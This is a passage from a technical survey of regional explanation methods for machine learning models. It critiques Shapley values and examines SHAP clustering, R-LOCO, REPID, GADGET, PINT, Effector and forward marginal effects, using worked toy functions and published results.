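| x₃ | 0.8 | switched off | 0.20 | 0 |
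| x₄ | 0.6 | switched off | 0.15 | 0 |
| x₆ | ≤ 0 | switch | −0.20 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With references from the whole population, x₃ outranks x₂, and x₄ ties with it. The features are independent and the values are exact, so neither correlation nor sampling error causes this ranking. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the same reversal occurs for other functions, and that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero.

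### Whether this is a mistake

Shapley values can be defended as answers to a different question, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) phrases as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. In the example the average is 0. Someone who knows that x₃ is 0.8 but doesn't know x₆ should expect a prediction of 0.4, so x₃ gives information about how the prediction for this input might differ from the average. Its credit of 0.20 is a correct answer to that question, but a reader would be wrong to take it to mean that the model used x₃ here.

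Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, make the choice of comparison explicit. If software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that received an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all essays. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives an example from football data in which the correct attribution depends on the comparison. A goalkeeper's rating of 82 for reflexes contributes positively to his predicted value when he is compared with all players or all goalkeepers, but negatively when he is compared with the best goalkeepers.

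Merrick and Taly also prove that when a method replaces missing features with values from a reference input, the Shapley values for a set of references are the average of the Shapley values for each reference separately. This explains the leak in the example. Half the references have x₆ ≤ 0, so the model applies the same formula to them as to the input, and x₃ gets no attribution. The other half have x₆ > 0, and compared with these x₃ gets half its value on average. Averaging the two halves gives the ¼. Keeping only the references from the input's own region, where x₆ ≤ 0, removes the leak.

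This remedy has three limits. First, the switch x₆ also drops to zero, like x₂ in the 3x₁x₂ example. Second, the region must be a box, with separate limits on each feature. The calculation builds artificial inputs by mixing values from the input and a reference, and these mixtures always stay inside a box. In a region such as "x₁ and x₂ have the same sign", mixing (1, 1) with (−1, −1) produces (1, −1), which lies outside the region, so the leak can return. Third, the analyst needs to know the regions in advance, although the clustering was meant to find them.

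Correlated features can also lead SHAP to credit a feature the model doesn't use. Merrick and Taly consider a hiring model that accepts every man and no women, applied to a male applicant who is good at lifting. In their data, all good lifters are men. One version of SHAP fills in missing features with values that typically accompany the known ones, so learning that the applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man. That version credits sex and lifting with 0.05 each. A version that ignores the correlation when filling in values gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting.

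In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study attributions, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline and that treat each feature separately when the model has no interactions. They show that, for sufficiently flexible models, no test based on these attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising a feature near a given input will raise the prediction. In the example, raising x₃ from 0.8 to 1 increases its Shapley value from 0.20 to 0.25 while the prediction stays at 0.6. The slope of f correctly shows that x₃ has no effect here, since it is 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 0 for the other features.

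### The practice of clustering SHAP values

Analysts were clustering SHAP values before GAM appeared. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, called this "supervised clustering". It is useful mainly because all SHAP values have the same units as the model's output. Raw features may be in dollars, years or metres, so someone has to decide how many dollars count as much as a year. With SHAP values, a difference in income matters only as much as it changes the prediction.

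Lundberg and colleagues trained XGBoost on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then clustered the SHAP values of 2,000 people. They started with each person in a separate group, merged similar groups step by step, and measured at each step how much of the variation in predictions the groups explained. Groups based on SHAP values explained more than groups based on an older attribution method for trees, both here and on gene data related to Alzheimer's disease. They did not compare SHAP values with raw inputs. The measure is also a weak test of whether people in a group share the same reasons for their predictions, because grouping people by their predictions alone would score very well on it.

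Medical researchers took up the idea quickly. *Clusters in Explanation Space* (2019) used it to look for subtypes of cancer, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used it to group people who had a similar risk of death for similar reasons. The second paper also plotted SHAP values for a model of kidney disease, and risk increased roughly continuously from one side of the plot to the other. Dividing this continuum into clusters would create boundaries that the model doesn't have.

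In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) give an example where clustering SHAP values works. They simulated 1,500 inputs with ten features and three classes. Inputs tend to belong to class 1 if the first two features are both positive, to class 2 if both are negative, and to class 3 if the signs differ. A two-dimensional map of the raw data showed no meaningful clusters. Maps of the SHAP values showed four main clusters, one each for classes 1 and 2 and one for each of the two sign combinations in class 3, whether the model was a decision tree, XGBoost or a neural network. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) reports the same kind of result.

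The signs of the SHAP values matter here. On one route, the first feature has a positive SHAP value and the second a negative one, and on the other route the signs are reversed. The absolute scores that GAM uses would look much the same on both routes.

In Lin and Fukuyama's other tests, the groups depended heavily on the model:

- **Handwritten digits.** SHAP values from XGBoost, which was 96% accurate, formed a cluster for each digit. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, was 98% accurate, but only the digits 5, 7, 8 and 9 formed clusters and the rest merged. Lin and Fukuyama explain that the network recognises strokes wherever they occur. The same stroke falls on different pixels in different images, so a list of scores by pixel doesn't line up.
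- **Alzheimer's disease.** XGBoost produced several subgroups within each diagnosis. A neural network instead showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease. Part of the difference may come from the data, since the network could use only the 737 patients with complete records out of 2,422.

For the decision tree, the clusters were its leaves, the endpoints where it makes its predictions. SHAP values don't show what causes the disease, so the XGBoost clusters can't support Lin and Fukuyama's suggestion that patients in different subgroups might benefit from different treatments.

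Merrick and Taly instead take a single prediction, compute its Shapley values against each reference separately, and cluster the results. One person in the census data had a surprisingly low predicted chance of a high income. Capital gains had a Shapley value of only −0.03 when averaged over all references. Clustering showed that this average combined a large majority of references for whom capital gains made almost no difference with a group of 4.4% for whom the value was −0.70. The method avoids averaging over unlike comparisons, but it explains only one input at a time.

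### Clustering losses with R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel presented R-LOCO at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The name stands for "regional leave out covariates", where covariates are features. It builds on LOCO, an older global method that measures how much worse predictions become when a model has to do without a feature. R-LOCO has five steps:

1. Train one model on all the features, and another model without each feature in turn. With six features this takes seven models.
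2. For each input and each feature, calculate how much the loss grows when the feature is missing. Each input now has one number per feature.
3. Cluster the inputs by these numbers. By default R-LOCO uses affinity propagation, which picks representative inputs and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
4. Average the numbers within each cluster. This average serves as the explanation for every member.
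5. Assign a new input to the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original features.

The procedure needs only a table of inputs and predictions, so an analyst can use it without access to the model being explained. However, the explanation describes how well newly trained models can reproduce those predictions, and it is only as faithful as those models are.

Suppose the new models for the two-formula function are perfect and the loss is squared error. When x₆ ≤ 0, the best prediction without x₁ is x₂, so the loss grows by x₁². Removing x₃ changes nothing. Removing x₆ forces the model to predict halfway between the two formulas, so the loss grows by (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)²/4. For the input in the earlier table, the six increases in loss are 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0, 0 and 0.16, with exactly zero for the switched-off features.

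For each possible representation, the next table lists the average of each correct group and the share of inputs closer to their own group's average than to the other group's. K-means can settle on the correct groups only if this share is high.

| Representation | Average when x₆ ≤ 0 | Average when x₆ > 0 | Closer to own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | x₆ is −0.5, others 0 | x₆ is 0.5, others 0 | 100% |
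| Shapley values | all 0 | all 0 | none, the averages coincide |
| Absolute Shapley values | x₁, x₂: 0.375; x₃, x₄: 0.125 | x₁, x₂: 0.125; x₃, x₄: 0.375 | about 94% |
| Growth in squared loss | x₁, x₂: 0.33; x₃, x₄: 0 | x₁, x₂: 0; x₃, x₄: 0.33 | 100% |

Clustering the raw inputs scores 100%, but five other divisions fit the K-means objective equally well. Ordinary Shapley values fail because positive and negative scores cancel within each group. Taking absolute values fixes most of this problem, so the leak alone doesn't prevent clustering. Losses separate the groups perfectly, at least when the models trained without each feature are also perfect.

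R-LOCO's final explanation is coarser than these numbers. If it finds the two correct groups, every input with x₆ ≤ 0 gets a score of 0.33 for each of x₁, x₂ and x₆, so an input with x₁ = 0 gets the same score for x₁ as one with x₁ = 1.

Assigning new inputs is another weak point, because step 5 goes back to using distances between raw inputs. Suppose one cluster contains inputs with x₁ near 0.9 or −0.9, which have the same loss, and another contains inputs with x₁ near 0. A new input with x₁ = 0.8 belongs in the first cluster, but its average distance along x₁ is 0.9 from the first cluster and 0.8 from the second. Unless the other features outweigh this difference, step 5 assigns it to the wrong cluster. The published formula also compares total distances instead of averages, which favours small clusters.

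Correlation between features distorts the losses. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that in a linear model the LOCO score of a feature is its squared weight times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, each keeps only 19% of the score it would have if they were independent. If they are identical, both scores are zero, since the model can do without either. A group of inputs for which the model relies on two near-duplicates would look like a group for which it relies on neither. Verdinelli and Wasserman still recommend a version of LOCO over Shapley values, which correlation also distorts and which take far longer to compute.

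### What the theorem guarantees

Amoukou and Brunel prove that R-LOCO avoids the leak under certain conditions. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns functions that follow a different linear formula in each of several boxes. If a cluster lies entirely within one box, its scores depend only on the formula for that box. This is because every member uses the same formula, and removing a feature that plays no part in the boundaries can't move an input into another box.

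The proof covers only features that don't affect the boundaries, but the theorem is stated without this restriction. The switch x₆ is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. If the second formula became 3x₃ + 3x₄, the average score of x₆ among inputs with x₆ ≤ 0 would rise from 0.33 to 1.67, even though nothing had changed for those inputs. The rise is reasonable for a switch, because crossing the boundary would then make a bigger difference.

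Requiring pure clusters is also demanding, because the analyst can't check purity without knowing the boxes. Amoukou and Brunel show that the scores get worse gradually as impurity increases. If 10% of a cluster comes from the wrong half of the two-formula function, x₃ gets an average score of about 0.03 instead of 0, while x₁ gets 0.30. They suggest checking how much the scores vary within each cluster. In one example, the average variance was 0.002 for R-LOCO and 0.012 for clusters of raw inputs.

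Networks with ReLU activations also follow a different linear formula in each of many regions, which Amoukou and Brunel cite as a reason the leak in Shapley values matters for deep learning. But the theorem is of little use for such networks. A neuron switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs crosses a threshold, so the regions are usually not boxes and almost every feature helps to define them.

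### Results of the tests

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three synthetic functions with known active features. The first is the two-formula function. The second also switches between two formulas, but these contain squares and square roots. The third adds two switching parts, each of which chooses between two products, such as x₁x₂ and x₄x₅. For each input, they counted how many of the k active features appeared among a method's top k, leaving out the switches. The table gives the average share over 50 runs.

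| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO given the correct groups | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Losses averaged within clusters of raw inputs | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| LOCO for the whole population | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Local Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Clustering by losses clearly helped on the first two functions. On the third it barely beat clustering the raw inputs. The score with the correct groups was 0.94, so most of the shortfall came from the clustering. One likely reason is that the products have very different weights. The losses for the features in the largest product are on average 27 times those in the smallest, so they dominate the distances.

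The raw-input clusters may have been wrong despite scoring well on the first function. The measure doesn't require pure clusters, since a cluster with 60% of its members from one half still ranks that half's active features first. It was also insensitive to the number of clusters, with K-means scoring between 0.96 and 0.98 on the first function for anywhere from 2 to 20 clusters.

The Shapley values' score of 0.41 is hard to explain. Given the fractions of ¾ and ¼, ranking exact Shapley values by size would put active features in about 80% of the top two places. Even if x₆ had wrongly taken one of the two places for every input, the share would be 47%. The leak is real, but something else in the experiment must have lowered the score, and R-LOCO's true lead on this function is probably much smaller than the one in the table.

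Amoukou and Brunel trained XGBoost on a diabetes dataset and on California house prices. For each method, they set the top-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO's rankings did best, followed by those of FD-Trees, which split the inputs by rules. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them within clusters did no better than using each input's own SHAP values. On the housing data, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, and FD-Trees were slightly better beyond that.

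Amoukou and Brunel conclude that SHAP values lack the information needed to find the groups. The toy function suggests a narrower conclusion, because absolute Shapley values nearly suffice there and signed ones fail only when K-means averages them. The test also suits R-LOCO, since both measure how much the error grows, while SHAP explains the prediction whether or not it is accurate.

All of these experiments used synthetic functions or XGBoost, so nobody has yet shown that R-LOCO works for deep networks. Applying it to images would be difficult, since it would require a separate model for every pixel, and removing a single pixel rarely matters because its neighbours contain almost the same information. Tabular data requires a moderate amount of computation. On the housing data, R-LOCO took 34 seconds, compared with 21 for SHAP, but almost all of R-LOCO's time was spent on training, and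 explaining further inputs took a fraction of a second.

### When the sign is the only difference

Squaring the losses has its own drawback, because it can hide the direction of a variable's effect. Amoukou and Brunel give the counterexample f = x₂ × sign(x₁), which equals x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative. Raising x₂ therefore has opposite effects in the two halves. The best prediction without x₁ is 0, because the two halves cancel, and the best prediction without x₂ is also 0. The loss grows by x₂² in both cases, so each input is represented by (x₂², x₂²) in both halves, and no clustering method can separate them.

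To fix this, they propose adding the signed change in the prediction when each feature is missing. Here that change equals f for both features. They say this makes the halves easy to separate, since the added numbers are −x₂ in one half and x₂ in the other. But x₂ can be positive or negative, as the table shows.

| x₁ | x₂ | Growth in loss | Signed change | Slope of f in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
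| −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1 |
| −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.5, −0.5 | 1 |

The first and last inputs belong to different halves but have identical numbers even after the repair. The signed change separates positive predictions from negative ones, which would separate the halves if x₂ were always positive.

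As with 3x₁x₂, Shapley values can't separate the halves, but slopes can. Slopes also separate the halves of the two-formula function, where they are 1 for the active features and 0 for the others. For a neural network, one backward pass gives the slopes for all features, but they miss any feature whose effect has levelled off. Slopes are useless for XGBoost, because its predictions change in steps and are flat in between. Measuring the change in the prediction over a wider interval, as an ICE curve does, avoids both problems, but the analyst has to choose the interval.

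## Splitting the input space with readable rules

ICE curves can separate inputs that Shapley values don't distinguish, but clustering the curves doesn't produce a description of the inputs in each cluster. A decision tree produces groups with descriptions, because it splits the inputs using questions such as "is x₂ positive?" Most decision trees are built to predict a label, but the trees in this section are built to find regions where a model's ICE curves for each feature have nearly the same shape, so that one curve per feature describes every input in the region.

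### What a good split reduces

The algorithm first shifts each ICE curve up or down until its average height is zero. This removes differences in height, which come from the other features' own effects, and leaves differences in shape. Let hᵢ(x) be the height of input i's centred curve when the feature of interest has the value x, and let m(x) be the average of these heights over a region. The heterogeneity of the region is

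L = Σᵢ Σₓ [hᵢ(x) − m(x)]²

The sums run over the inputs in the region and over a grid of values for the feature. For every possible question, the algorithm adds L for the two resulting regions and keeps the question with the lowest total.

In the toy model f = 3x₁x₂, half of the 100 inputs have x₂ = +1 and half have x₂ = −1, and the grid for x₁ is −1, 0, 1. The centred curves are the lines 3x₁ and −3x₁, and their average is zero everywhere. Each curve is 3 away from the average at both ends of the grid and touches it in the middle, so it contributes 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 to the sum of squared distances.

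| Division of the inputs | Curves in each region | Total heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 50 rising, 50 falling | 1,800 |
| Split on x₂ | all rising; all falling | 0 |
| Split on an irrelevant x₃, balanced | 25 rising, 25 falling in both | 1,800 |
| Split on an irrelevant x₃, unbalanced by chance | 30 rising, 20 falling; 20 rising, 30 falling | 1,728 |

In the last row, splitting on an irrelevant feature lowered the total by 4% by chance. A tree that compares many thresholds on many features will find larger chance reductions, so these methods need safeguards.

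### From clustering curves to growing trees

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) groups the ICE curves first and then looks for rules. For each feature, it clusters the curves by slope, because clustering them by height produced groups that looked plainly wrong. It then fits a one-question tree to separate each cluster from all the other inputs, and merges clusters that get nearly the same rule. The user sees the ordinary partial dependence curve together with its exceptions, such as "temperature increases bicycle rentals, but less so on weekdays".

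To test whether the exceptions add information, Britton rebuilt each prediction by adding up the heights of the curves that apply to the input. On several datasets, VINE's curves came closer to the model's predictions than partial dependence curves did.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, objected that VINE's user has to choose the number of clusters and that rules from separate trees can overlap. In their test function, the slope of x₂ depends on two other features:

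| | x₁ ≤ 0 | x₁ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ = 1 | −8 | 0 |
| x₃ = 0 | 8 | 16 |

No single condition identifies the inputs with slope 16, since only half the inputs with "x₃ = 0" have that slope, and the same is true of "x₁ > 0". If the clusters with slopes 8 and 16 both get the rule "x₃ = 0", VINE merges them and averages two different effects. When Herbinger and colleagues applied VINE to a random forest trained on this function, merging reduced five clusters to three, two of which still mixed curves with different slopes.

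REPID instead grows a single tree that minimises the heterogeneity directly. On the same forest, a split on x₃ removed 83.5% of the heterogeneity, and splitting both halves on x₁ removed another 14%. The slopes in the table imply shares of 80% and 20%, so the forest had learned the function fairly well. The four regions match the four cells of the table, and no input satisfies more than one region's rule.

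These percentages also rank the features that interact with the feature of interest. In a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, REPID attributed 28% of the heterogeneity in the effect of age to sex, 17% to passenger class, 13% to fare and 6% to the port of embarkation. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival fell steeply with age until their twenties. Women in the upper and middle classes, or with expensive tickets, had a high predicted chance of survival at any age. The other 36% remained within the regions, so the regional curves describe many passengers only roughly.

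REPID explains one feature at a time. A model with ten features may need ten trees with different regions, so an analyst can't point to one group of inputs and show how all ten features work there.

### One set of regions for several features

Herbinger and colleagues addressed this with GADGET, short for "generalized additive decomposition of global effects". The user chooses a set of features to explain and a set of features that the rules may use. GADGET then picks the split with the lowest heterogeneity summed over all the features to be explained. With one feature to explain and all others available for rules, it gives the same result as REPID.

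GADGET can also work with measures other than ICE curves, provided they satisfy a condition called local decomposability. The local effect of feature xⱼ on input i must have the form

hᵢ(xⱼ) = (effect of xⱼ alone) + (interactions of xⱼ with input i's other features)

An ordinary ICE curve does not meet this condition. For the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂, the ICE curve of x₁ also contains x₂ + x₃, which does not depend on x₁. If x₁ averages zero, centring the curve leaves x₁ + x₁x₂. The term x₁ is the same in every curve, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the regional average, and only the interaction x₁x₂ can make the curves differ.

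Herbinger and colleagues prove more generally that, under local decomposability, the heterogeneity of a feature depends only on its interactions. They also prove that if the rules can use every feature involved in those interactions, enough splits will reduce the heterogeneity to zero. Within each region, the joint effect of the explained features is then the sum of one curve per feature.

The second result doesn't limit the number of splits. A tree can always reach zero heterogeneity by giving every input its own region, but such a tree explains nothing. The search can also stall because it evaluates only one split at a time. Suppose f = x₁x₂x₃, where x₂ and x₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The slope of x₁ is +1 if x₂ and x₃ have the same sign and −1 otherwise. In a tree grown for x₁, a split on x₂ alone leaves both slopes equally common on each side, so it doesn't reduce the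 heterogeneity, although a further split on x₃ would remove all of it.

Herbinger and colleagues show that two other kinds of effect satisfy the condition:

- **Accumulated local effects (ALE).** The analyst divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each input that falls within an interval, the model makes one prediction with the feature at the lower end and one with it at the upper end. Averaging these differences within each interval and adding the averages from left to right gives the ALE curve. GADGET compares the differences before averaging. For 3x₁x₂ and an interval from 0.5 to 0.6, they are +0.3 and −0.3.
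- **SHAP dependence.** The analyst plots each input's Shapley value for a feature against the feature's value. GADGET fits a smooth curve through the points and measures their distances from it.

SHAP dependence compares only inputs with similar values of x₁, so it succeeds on 3x₁x₂, where clustering Shapley values fails. At x₁ = 1, the Shapley value of x₁ is 1.5 for some inputs and −1.5 for others, and splitting on x₂ separates the two groups.

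However, Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved. An interaction between two features appears at half its size in each feature's values, and one between three features at a third. Squaring the distances shrinks these fractions to a quarter and a ninth, so complex interactions are easy to miss. Recalculating the Shapley values inside each new region helps, because a split on one of three interacting features can leave an interaction between just two.

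### Simulations with known regions

Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on functions whose correct regions they knew. In one test, the outcome is x₃ + 3x₁ when x₃ is positive and x₃ − 3x₁ otherwise, plus noise. A neural network with ten hidden neurons learned this function from 500 inputs. GADGET split the data at x₃ = −0.003, very close to the true boundary at 0, and removed 99% of the heterogeneity.

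They then repeated the test 30 times at each of four levels of correlation between x₁ and x₃. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version of GADGET split first on x₃ in every run. At 0.9, the ALE version still did so in every run and the SHAP dependence version in 97% of runs, but the partial dependence version did so in only 70%. At this correlation, much of each ICE curve covers combinations of x₁ and x₃ that were rare in the network's training data. A model given the correct form of the function extrapolated better, and with it the partial dependence version split first on x₃ in 97% of runs.

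This is consistent with the theorem in the REPID paper that correlation between the feature of interest and the other features doesn't influence the splits, because the theorem applies to a fixed model. In practice, correlation affects what the model learns, and therefore the shape of the ICE curves.

In another test, the slope of x₁ depended on up to three other features at once, and the correct tree had five regions. The table gives the results for XGBoost over 30 runs.

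| Local effect used | Runs with the correct second-level splits | Median number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| Centred ICE curves | 90% | 5 |
| ALE | 93% | 7 |
| SHAP, recalculated in each region | 87% | 5 |
| SHAP, not recalculated | 10% | 2 |

Without recalculation, GADGET usually stopped after the first split, as expected from the smaller weight on complex interactions. ALE was robust to correlation and found the right splits, but it then kept splitting and produced extra regions.

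### Checking for interactions that are only noise

ICE curves can differ because of noise or overfitting, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* cautions. Herbinger and colleagues therefore recommend selecting the interacting features before running GADGET. Their procedure, PINT (permutation-based interaction detection), estimates how much the curves would differ if the features had no relation to the outcome:

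1. Shuffle the outcomes among the training inputs and retrain the model.
2. Measure the heterogeneity of each feature in the retrained model.
3. Repeat this 100 or 200 times.
4. Keep a feature only if its heterogeneity in the original model exceeds about 95% of the values from the shuffled data.

Shuffling the outcomes breaks their link with the features but preserves the correlations among the features. The comparison has to include these correlations because they can produce spurious interactions.

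In a test with four features and an outcome of pure noise, PINT selected each feature in about 5% of 1,000 runs, as intended. When the outcome also contained an interaction between x₁ and x₂, PINT selected both features more often as the interaction grew stronger, eventually in nearly every run. Its false detections of the other two features fell to zero.

In a harder test, x₃ was nearly a copy of x₂, but only x₁ and x₂ interacted. PINT always rejected x₃ and the irrelevant x₄, and almost always kept x₁ and x₂. Without PINT, GADGET also split on x₃ and occasionally on x₄. For partial dependence with 300 inputs, running PINT before GADGET reduced the median number of regions from four to three. The regions removed 92% of the heterogeneity of x₁, compared with 94% without PINT. With 500 inputs, the median stayed at four.

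PINT can select the wrong feature when a near-copy is easier to learn from than the original. In one example, the outcome depends on x₁ multiplied by the exponential of x₂, and x₃ is almost exactly that exponential. PINT selected x₃ in more than 5% of runs. Herbinger and colleagues count these selections as errors because x₃ has no role in generating the data, but they also think the model probably learned the simpler product x₁x₃. If so, PINT correctly detected an interaction that the model uses.

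PINT may also miss weak interactions. A model trained on real outcomes relies mostly on the strongest features, while a model trained on shuffled outcomes picks up random patterns in all of them. Herbinger and colleagues use this difference to explain why false detections fell to zero, but it also means that a feature with a small but real interaction must exceed a high threshold to be detected.

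Retraining is the biggest obstacle to using PINT for deep learning. The method requires the training data and at least a hundred new models, and its published tests used support vector machines and random forests, which take much less computation to train than a large network.

### Bicycle rentals on working days and days off

Herbinger and colleagues applied both methods to a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from ten features. PINT selected only the hour and whether the day is a working day. GADGET, using ALE, then split the data once, into working and non-working days, which removed 88% of the heterogeneity of these two features. On working days, predicted rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes and dip in between. On other days, they peak around midday.

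PINT had detected no interaction between temperature and any other feature. GADGET was still allowed to use temperature in its rules, since it might plausibly affect when people ride. GADGET then split the working days by temperature, which removed a further 15% of the heterogeneity in the effect of the hour. The heterogeneity in the effect of temperature fell by only 3%. A feature can therefore be useful for defining groups even if PINT rejects it.

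Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, provide a Python package that carries out this kind of analysis automatically. It reports three scores:

- **Importance** measures how much a feature's average curve varies.
- **Heterogeneity** is the typical distance between a local effect and the average curve. Effector takes the square root of the average squared distance, so the score has the same units as the prediction. For x₁ in the toy model, it is 3 before the split on x₂ and 0 after it.
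- **Explained variance** measures how well the curves reproduce the model when added together, much like Britton's check. In the toy model, the curves explain none of the variance before the split and all of it afterwards.

The example is a neural network with three hidden layers, trained on the same bicycle data. The hour of the day had an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96, both the highest of any feature. Effector split the hour's curve into working days and days off, then split the days off by temperature and the working days by year. These splits lowered the heterogeneity to 55 rentals.

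One curve per feature explained 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Effector then tested separate curves for other features too, and kept only the splits that raised the explained variance by at least 1 percentage point.

| Feature whose curve is split | Gain on its own | Gain after the accepted splits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 18.7 | (first split) | accepted |
| Temperature | 2.4 | 1.1 | accepted |
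| Year | 2.6 | −0.6 | rejected |
| Working day | 5.5 | −4.5 | rejected |

The two accepted splits raised the explained variance to 90.2%. Splitting the working-day curve by hour looked useful on its own because an interaction between two features makes both of their curves vary. But once the hour has separate curves for working days and days off, this split counts the same interaction twice, which heterogeneity alone would not have revealed.

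Effector's search is also fast. On 10,000 inputs with five features, computing the ICE curves took 2.7 times as long as running the model once on all the data, and finding the regions then took about a millisecond. SHAP dependence was 10 to 100 times slower.

Unlike GADGET, Effector gives each feature its own regions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) defends this choice with the same bicycle data. Humidity doesn't interact with any other feature there, but a shared tree would still split its curve by working day because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. But separate trees don't produce subpopulations. With ten features and two levels of splits each, the regions could combine in about a million ways, and two inputs that share a curve for the hour may have different curves for temperature.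 GADGET's shared regions are better suited to describing groups of inputs, and Herbinger and colleagues build on them in GRANITE, which looks for regions where different explanation methods agree.

### Averaging the effect of one specific change

Sometimes a user wants to know only what a particular change would do. A forward marginal effect is the difference in the prediction when a feature increases by a chosen step h:

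FME = f(x + h, other features) − f(x, other features)

For f = 3x₁x₂ and a step of 1 in x₁, the effect is 3x₂, which is +3 for the half of the inputs where x₂ = 1 and −3 for the half where x₂ = −1. Because each input's effect is a single number instead of a curve, an ordinary regression tree can find groups with similar effects.

*fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Raising the temperature by 5°C increases the prediction by 307 rentals on average. A tree with one split divides the days at about 16°C. The same change increases the prediction by an average of 728 rentals on days up to that temperature and decreases it by an average of 196 on warmer days. The standard deviation of the effects is 611 across all days, and 437 and 355 within the two groups.

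This split could arise without an interaction. If the same hump-shaped temperature curve applied to every day, a warmer day would still bring more riders in winter and fewer in a heatwave. The centred ICE curves would be identical, so REPID would make no split. Grouping inputs by forward marginal effects separates those whose predictions respond differently to a change, whether the difference comes from an interaction or from the curved effect of a single feature.

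The result also depends on the step size. Comparing only the two ends of a step can miss a rise and fall between them. Löwe and colleagues therefore measure how closely a straight line between the two predictions matches the model's predictions along the step, with 1 meaning a perfect match. When temperature was raised by 5°C and humidity lowered by 10 percentage points at the same time, the average was only 0.36. Small steps keep inputs closer to the data than ICE curves, which cover the feature's whole range. The package can also exclude inputs that a step would move outside the observed ranges, which removed 48 of the 731 days in the temperature example.

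### How many regions to allow

An analyst can limit a tree's depth, set a minimum number of inputs per region, or require a minimum benefit from each new split. REPID and GADGET use a parameter γ for the last of these, and split a region only if doing so removes at least γ times as much heterogeneity as the previous split. Herbinger and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.1 and 0.25 and a maximum depth of 3 to 6, which allows up to 8 regions at depth 3 and up to 64 at depth 6.

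These settings matter little when an interaction is abrupt, like the difference between working days and days off, but a great deal when it is smooth. Suppose x₂ in f = 3x₁x₂ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The slope of f with respect to x₁ then varies continuously from −3 to 3, and the best a tree can do is cut the range of x₂ into equal pieces.

| Regions | Heterogeneity left in the effect of x₁ | Range of slopes within one region |
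|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6 |
| 2 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.6% | 0.75 |

The first split removes 75% of the heterogeneity. Splitting either half removes 9.4%, or 12.5% as much as the first split, and this ratio stays the same at every later level. The tree therefore stops at two regions with γ = 0.15, but continues until it reaches another limit with γ = 0.1. Both values are within the recommended range, so the number of "subpopulations" here depends on the analyst's settings, not the model. The boundaries are also artificial, since the model treats inputs with x₂ = −0.01 and x₂ = 0.01 almost identically. A formula would describe such a model better than any tree, but *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) notes that ICE curves don't reveal whether the underlying function is a sum or a product.

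Each split removes less of the heterogeneity when a feature interacts smoothly with several others. If the slope of x₁ depended equally on ten independent features like x₂, one split would remove only 7.5% of the heterogeneity. Splitting on all ten once would create 1,024 regions and still leave 25%. Accordingly, Herbinger and colleagues say that GADGET works well when the inputs fall into groups with similar effects and the interactions are not too local.

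Their example with the most features is a random forest that detects spam from 57 features of an email, mostly the frequencies of particular words and characters. They dropped the features whose ICE curves hardly differed, which left 30, and PINT reduced these to 12. GADGET then found five regions, starting with a split on how often the dollar sign appears. The regions removed 67% of the heterogeneity of the 12 features. The five sets of curves alone don't show that a third of it remains, so they need to come with that figure or with a band showing the spread around each curve.

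The rules can be unstable, because a small change in the data can alter an early split and every split after it. Highly correlated features add to this problem, because either one can define almost the same region and the choice between them may be an accident of the sample.

Readable rules also require features that are meaningful on their own. The spam rules make sense because someone had already converted each email into word and character counts. A reader couldn't learn what a group of photographs has in common from a rule about the brightness of one pixel. Britton limited VINE to tabular data because "feature" means something so different in images and text.

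## Splitting the input space so that explanation methods agree

REPID and GADGET look for regions where one curve per feature describes every input. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues instead looked for regions where several explanation methods agree, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (2024). GRANITE (Herbinger and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) generalises this approach.

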